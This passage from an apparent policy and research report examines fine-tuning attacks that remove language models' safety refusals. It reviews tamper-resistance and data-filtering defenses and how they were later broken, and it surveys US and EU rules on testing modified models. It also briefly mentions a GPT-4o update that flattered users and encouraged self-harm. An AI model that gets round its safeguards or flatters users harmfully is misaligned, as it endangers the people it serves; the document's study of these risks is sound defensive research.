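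### What OpenAI changed, and what is known about hosts in 2026

Qi and colleagues warned that OpenAI might add safeguards after learning of their attacks, which could prevent others from reproducing the experiments. They considered this trade-off acceptable.

By December 2023, when Pelrine and colleagues tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service, a stricter filter rejected openly harmful data for GPT-4, but OpenAI still accepted the same data for GPT-3.5. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues found that the service checked each fine-tuned model against OpenAI's usage policies before releasing it to the customer. It is unclear whether the disclosure prompted either change.

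Outsiders can see little of what providers check, and publishing a full description would help attackers. The assessments published in 2026 are cautious. Tse and colleagues noted in November that customers can use fine-tuning services to override the guardrails of hosted models. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how well safeguards survive modification, includes attacks designed to evade screening of customers' data. Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of disguised harmful data as an open technical problem.

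### Training a model to resist tampering

Once the weights are public, any lasting protection has to be in the weights. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed training models to be hard to adapt to harmful tasks but easy to adapt to useful ones. Peter Henderson later worked with Qi on the 2023 attacks.

The aim was to make harmful adaptation require so many examples, so much computation, or both, that an attacker would rather start from scratch. This standard is demanding but useful, because releasing a model that gives an attacker no head start adds little to the risk from that kind of attack.

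The method relies on meta-learning, which here means shaping how a model will respond to later training. The developer makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task, as an attacker would. The developer then measures how well the copy learned the task and adjusts the original so that the next copy will learn it less well. Further training preserves the original's performance on its intended tasks.

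Henderson and colleagues tested this on a small BERT-style model, an older kind of language model used mostly to analyze text. They tried to stop others from adapting it to identify a person's gender while leaving it able to identify their profession. Their method, which simulated the later fine-tuning during training, largely succeeded. A simpler approach, which trained the model against the harmful task without this simulation, did little to make the attack harder.

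Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama 3 8B, a model that writes text. Their method is called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. They first scrambled the model's internal processing of text about weapons, then ran 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks, each of which updated the weights 64 times. In simplified form, they looked for the weights θ that minimize

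$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where a is a simulated attack and a(θ) the weights after it. The first term is small if the attacked model is still very uncertain about what comes next in a hazardous text. The second is small if the model before the attack still handles ordinary text well. The two λs set how much each goal counts, and the symbol 𝔼 means an average over the simulated attacks.

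Tamirisa and colleagues measured the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions aren't hazardous themselves, and random guessing scores 25%. The table shows figures from a revised version of the paper, averaged over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack.

| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Four other methods, after attack |
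|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% to 66.0% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% to 47.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% to 42.2% |

TAR also lowered the model's score on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It did much less to protect refusals, the behavior the 2023 attacks had removed. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3.

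The formula also shows a weakness in this approach. The developer trains against an average over the attacks it thought to simulate, but an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, including one the developer never considered.

### Why the claims proved fragile

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, each one an update of the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested that claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). They also tested representation noising, which trains a model so that its internal calculations on harmful text look like random noise. Four members of the team, including Qi and Henderson, had worked on the 2023 attacks.

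They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, with five runs of each. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the other raised the model's biosecurity score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each of the three was above 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the earlier researchers had not misreported anything. But the outcome depended heavily on chance, and an attacker can try again. If an attack has a probability p of success on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

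$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of working at least once in five tries, and an 89% chance in ten. Averaging over runs therefore makes a safeguard look stronger than it is against an attacker who can try several times.

Representation noising had a similar problem. Its developers reported that a protected Llama 2 still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attack with two of the original settings, the worst of five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

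Small changes to the test could affect the results as much as changes to the attack. The first released TAR model scored close to 25% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, but more than 45% when the testers presented the same questions differently. It evidently still had some of the knowledge its developers thought they had removed. A corrected version did not have this problem, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is.

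Other side effects were worse than the original tests had suggested. The corrected TAR model's score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming. The training, intended to protect one safeguard, also weakened the model's refusals. The model's harmfulness rate on the requests that Qi and colleagues assembled in 2023 rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

Qi, Wei and colleagues did not conclude that such research was useless. A method that fails against determined attackers may still hinder others, or keep honest users from damaging a model by accident. They wanted developers to specify which attacks a safeguard is supposed to withstand, as safe manufacturers do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The revised TAR paper makes a narrower claim of this kind, reporting resistance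 to hundreds of fine-tuning steps and acknowledging that robustness varies with the type of attack.

By 2026, defenses against harmful modification had not improved much. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps when researchers other than their developers run the attacks, and any that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples restored supposedly deleted knowledge. The number of steps is also a poor measure of effort, since even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. With enough training on enough data, an attacker can undo any safeguard.

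### Leaving the knowledge out

Methods like TAR are meant to suppress knowledge a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning such knowledge in the first place. If fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place, as Jain and colleagues had argued, an attacker can recover suppressed knowledge with little training. It is harder to teach the model something it never learned.

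The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For all but one model, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the text.

They filtered the text in two stages to limit the computation needed for hundreds of millions of documents. A simple program first searched for suspicious words from a list, and more than 90% of the documents passed this check. A small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labeled, then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list had caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents, including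 many harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues also used the biosecurity questions from WMDP, but had to revise the test first because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They made one set of 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone, and another of 1,076 in which the model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second set, and did not appear to do worse on subjects other than biology.

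The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazard-related biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those other safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

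This is the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard can survive fine-tuning, but the attack was still small, using about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. The 1% allowance in Anthropic's 2023 policy would permit an attack about 18 times as long. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps cost around $200, as much as Lermen and colleagues spent to remove Llama 2's refusals.

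O'Brien and colleagues expected data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. Their 24,453 documents came from other researchers, whose project had spent more than $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and questions. An attacker without such a collection might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, and dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain than the milder substitute used in the experiment. But if the first attacker publishes the resulting model or data, later attackers won't have to pay for their own.

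### What a filter does not stop

A model can use information supplied in its prompt even if it never learned that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the models trained on filtered data did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text made them worse at using the passages, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

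How serious this is depends on what the user could do without the model. Someone who can find the right paper can already get the information, so a model that only repeats it adds little. A model that explains a difficult paper or combines several may add more. Casper and colleagues point out that experts search the web more effectively than novices, and that a model ignorant of a field may be at the same disadvantage as a novice. They knew of no direct test of this idea in large models.

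Filtering also does little to preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, which had been trained with harmful and toxic text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggested that a model needs precise facts to help with a scientific task, and that these come from a small part of its training text. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such facts. In the earlier formula h = w × a, filtering can lower a, the share of answers that would help someone do harm, but it does not keep an attacker from raising w, the model's willingness to answer.

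Some harmful knowledge is also useful, which limits what a developer can filter out of a model's training data. For example, knowledge of how to break into a computer network overlaps heavily with knowledge of how to defend one, and a filter that removed both would make the model less useful to defenders. Filtering has worked best on whole scientific fields and less well on narrow topics. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in a trial on gpt-oss. Developers often don't report how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another fails.

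Some objections would apply even to an effective filter. *Position*, which examines how people could misuse alignment methods, points out that filtering allows a developer to suppress any information it considers unwanted. A method that removes weapons research from training data could also remove information about a government's crimes. Someone who alters public data could also influence the models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing.

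### Newer methods and their use

Researchers have since tried to make missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To make a model with 1 billion weights match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone. The trade-off between resistance and the loss of other knowledge improved in larger models, though 1 billion weights is very small by current standards.

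*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. A developer could therefore filter early and later train a version for trusted users on the sensitive material at a reasonable cost. The same retraining would be quite expensive for an attacker. The paper describes filtering as a blunt tool for information with both good and bad uses, but safer than relying on current safeguards added after pretraining.

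A related approach stores the dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer deletes before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents this as a way around filtering's main practical problem, the difficulty of accurately labeling enormous amounts of text. A single training run can then produce one model with the sensitive ability and another without it, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

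Tse and colleagues rank filtering training data among the most durable defenses available for released weights, and large developers increasingly use it. But "filtering" can cover very different practices. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new model's training text, but leaves filters for particular harms to future work. A developer's statement that it filtered its data therefore doesn't show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Testers would still have to fine-tune the model and measure how much of that knowledge they could restore.

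### How far hosted and released models differ

In 2023 Qi and colleagues argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That was a fair description of OpenAI's service at the time, and the warning still applies to any company that lets customers fine-tune a model without testing the result. But hosts can do more to prevent harmful fine-tuning than they did in 2023, while developers that release weights still have no dependable way to preserve a model's refusals.

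Hosted and open-weight models differ most clearly in what a developer can do after something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

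Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data narrows the gap between released and hosted models, because that safeguard remains in the weights after release. It also benefits hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a host could keep sensitive biology out of its model and let approved researchers access that material through a separate database. If the weights are released, anyone who has the documents can give them to the model.

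Tse and colleagues would tolerate more dangerous ability in a hosted model than in released weights because a host keeps more control, but they acknowledge that this allowance depends on how well the host's controls work. For released weights, a finding that a model lacks dangerous knowledge is more durable than a good refusal score, particularly if testers have tried and failed to teach it that knowledge. However, the finding holds only for attackers with no better data and no larger budget than the testers had.

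## Who must test a model after someone else modifies it

No technical safeguard reliably prevents harmful modification, so the law has to determine who is responsible for a modified model. The parties involved are usually the developer that tested the original, whoever modified it, and the person who gets hurt.

### A tutoring company and its students

Qi and colleagues gave the example of an education company that fine-tunes a model for a tutoring app for schoolchildren. The company may trust the developer's safety training and take no precautions of its own. If fine-tuning on its harmless lesson material weakens the model's refusals, nobody may notice until a student receives harmful content unrelated to schoolwork.

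Qi and colleagues thought it was unclear whether anyone would be liable under US law at the time. The developer could argue that fine-tuning broke the causal link, since the model it tested would have refused. The company that fine-tuned the model could reply that it had only added training examples to a model sold as safe. Qi and colleagues advised that this company must invest as much in safety as the original developer did. Few companies could match Meta's work on Llama 2, but any company could test the model on a few hundred harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, at very little cost.

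A person who removes refusals on purpose will not test the modified model, and a victim may be unable to find that person or collect any money from them. The victim's best hope is then to sue the developer. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer's liability for a modified product often depends on whether it could have foreseen the modification. Since October 2023 a developer can hardly claim that it could not foresee the removal of refusals, though courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product.

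California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both the developer and the tutoring company. Both can still dispute causation and argue that others were at fault, so the developer can still argue that fine-tuning broke the causal link between its model and the harm.

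The law is clearer in the European Union, where the new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as the manufacturer. A tutoring company that fine-tunes downloaded weights probably meets this definition. It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes a model through a hosted service does, because the modification takes place on the developer's own machines. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so it would not cover a hobbyist who publishes a model without refusals.

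### The 2023 executive order

After the fine-tuning papers, the first important rule on who must look for dangers before harm occurs, rather than who is liable afterward, was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One such task was helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer shipped it with safeguards against such uses, so a high refusal rate did not exempt it.

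Developers of such models had to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. The order did not tell them to fine-tune a model for harm before testing it, and a bad result did not block release. Until the Commerce Department set another threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text, the largest Llama 2 took

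$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(2\times10^{12})=8.4\times10^{23}$$

operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The reporting duty would not have covered any of the Llama 2 models that researchers attacked in 2023.

A separate part of the order described the removal of safeguards from models with released weights as a substantial security risk and directed the Commerce Department to study what happens when people fine-tune such models. In a July 2024 report, the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised against restricting released weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty before the department had finished a permanent rule.

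### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, dealt with modified models more directly. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The developer's safety plan would also have had to explain how its tests assessed the risks from later modifications.

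The developer also had to take reasonable care to keep the model's "derivatives", including copies fine-tuned by other people, from causing critical harm. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new model, with duties of their own, only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The original developer would have remained responsible for any cheaper fine-tuning, including every attack published in 2023 and that of the hypothetical attacker with $1 million in OpenAI's later tests of gpt-oss.

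This addressed the fine-tuning objection by putting the duty on the only party certain to exist before release. It also made developers answerable for what strangers did with their weights, which is why Howard thought an earlier draft would end open releases. The final text required reasonable care, not a guarantee, so he may have overstated the effect. But nobody knows what care a court would have considered reasonable for a safeguard that anyone can remove for $200. A cautious developer might have concluded that only withholding the weights would meet that standard.

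Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The company that puts such a model on the market, called its provider, must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, whether or not the company releases the weights.

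In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. In principle, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original:

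$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

The largest Llama 2 took 1.7 million processor-hours to pretrain, so the threshold for it would be about 570,000 hours. At the $1.50 an hour that Gade and colleagues assumed, $200 buys 133 hours. A modifier would have to use more than 4,000 times as much computation as the 2023 attackers could afford before becoming a provider. Even the $1 million attack that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss would fall short of the threshold.

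The one-third test sensibly spares thousands of small businesses from documenting models they have barely changed, but it is a poor measure of lost safety. By the Commission's own principle, removing the safeguards from a very capable model could greatly affect systemic risk, yet the change would fall below the numerical threshold. Below that threshold, the rules for general-purpose models do not require anyone to test the modified version.

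The EU's rules put some pressure on the original provider. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it commit to safeguards robust enough, given how they release the model, to withstand adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks. A provider that took this seriously could not rely on training a model to refuse harmful requests if it then released the weights. It would have to make sure the model lacked dangerous capabilities, or withhold the weights. Meta declined to sign the code.

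The tutoring company falls under a different part of the Act, which regulates finished systems by their use. Software that evaluates students' learning, including to decide what they study next, counts as high-risk. If the app does this, the company must test the system it plans to offer, including the fine-tuned model. Advocates of regulating uses had wanted something close to this, and it suits cases where a company damages a model's safety training by accident. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these requirements.

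### State laws on frontier developers

By late 2026, three American states had laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, which leaves most decisions about testing to the developer.

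California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain in their frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Releasing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. But SB 53 does not require the assessment to cover what other people could turn the model into, so a developer could comply by testing only the shipped model and describing that policy accurately.

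SB 53 also leaves unclear whether someone who fine-tunes another company's model can become a "frontier developer." The law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." This wording could be meant only to stop a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting its own training into smaller pieces. It could also mean that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model must count the operations already used to train it, and so crosses the threshold with any amount of fine-tuning. Even then, a small firm would have to produce only a basic report, because the duty to summarize risk assessments depends on revenue.

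New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have addressed the fine-tuning objection by requiring developers to describe how they test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Before signing the act that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and mostly left developers to decide how to handle that objection.

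Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, but the audits cover only the developer, not the tutoring company or the person who publishes an uncensored copy.

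### The bills before Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress as of December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation program and let the government block dangerous models.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised it, and the revision contains no binding federal safety standards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the original text, includes an idea missing from the state laws. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, and its examples include enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights. The developer would have to publish a new report on such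 a change, including the results of its risk assessments. A company that had tested a model as a hosted chatbot could not simply reuse that work when it let customers fine-tune the model or gave the weights away.

That is the right moment for another test, because other people can then change the model. The bill's definition of a substantial change has two weaknesses. It is circular, because a change counts only if it "necessitates" a risk assessment, and the regulator would have 180 days to write the actual criteria. It also doesn't require the new assessment to include versions fine-tuned for harm. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization, which would report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate.

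The original bill also addresses marginal risk by excluding harm from information that people could already find in similar form outside a foundation model. A developer could cite a textbook, but not a rival's released weights, as evidence that the information was already available. Anthropic chose the same baseline in 2023.

Like SB 53, the bill is unclear about people who fine-tune someone else's model. It counts fine-tuning that "the developer applies," while the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) counts the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification, without specifying who carries them out. The difference could determine whether a start-up that sells a modified frontier model has any duties.

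Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the evaluation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says companies should show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use (quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Either bill would meet the fine-tuning objection only if the evaluators also tested modified versions. Government evaluators would be well placed to do this because they would work where the weights are and would not profit from a reassuring result.

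Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help a company that an AI agent hacked by mistake. It fits fine-tuning less well, because a scammer's modified model does what the scammer intends. Much would depend on whose intentions count and whether a model is still the developer's after someone else changes it. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a broader change in a draft meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

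An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), puts the modifier under the same duties as the developer. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it two years after their 2023 framework, which had not mentioned fine-tuning. The bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, and the open release of a system as deployment. Developers would have to submit their systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy. The modified version would therefore get its own test, but only if its maker submitted it, and people who remove refusals on purpose are the least likely to do so.

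| Rule | Status | Version tested | Who tests | Fine-tuning objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Original, classified by ability despite its safeguards | Developer | Partly met |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Original, allowing for later modifications | Developer | Met, for the largest models |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Original; modified version only above one third of the computation | Original provider; modifier above the line | Partly met |
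| California SB 53 | In force | Original and substantially modified versions | Developer | Mostly ignored |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | From January 2027 | Much as in California | Developer | Mostly ignored |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Developer's own models | Developer, with outside audits from 2028 | Mostly ignored |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced 2025 | Original and substantially modified systems | Department of Energy | Partly met |
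| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced 2026; since revised | Original, and again when the developer allows fine-tuning or releases weights | Developer, with outside review of the largest | Partly met |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 2026 | Model submitted for approval | Independent organizations | Depends on the evaluation standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Model before internal or external use | Government | Depends on the evaluation standards |

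### Federal review and released weights

While Congress debates, the Trump administration has been reviewing frontier models before release. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that, in August 2026, the review was supposed to be voluntary and American companies' open-weight models were exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the framework. If the report is right, the government's approach was backwards in light of the fine-tuning results, because it examined the models that a company can still correct or withdraw and left out the ones it cannot.

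Competition from China is one reason to regulate American open models lightly. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories have become the default source of released weights worldwide, and that developers who want a model they can modify increasingly start from a Chinese one. It calls for a safe harbor for open weights, which would give legal protection to those who meet set conditions. Strict duties on American developers alone could push more users toward models that no American regulator has tested.

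The same trend makes it riskier to rely only on the original developer for testing. An American court or agency may have little power over a laboratory in Beijing, but it has authority over an American company that fine-tunes the laboratory's model and sells the result. If a school buys a tutoring app built on Chinese weights, the company that modified the model may be the only party that American rules can require to test it.
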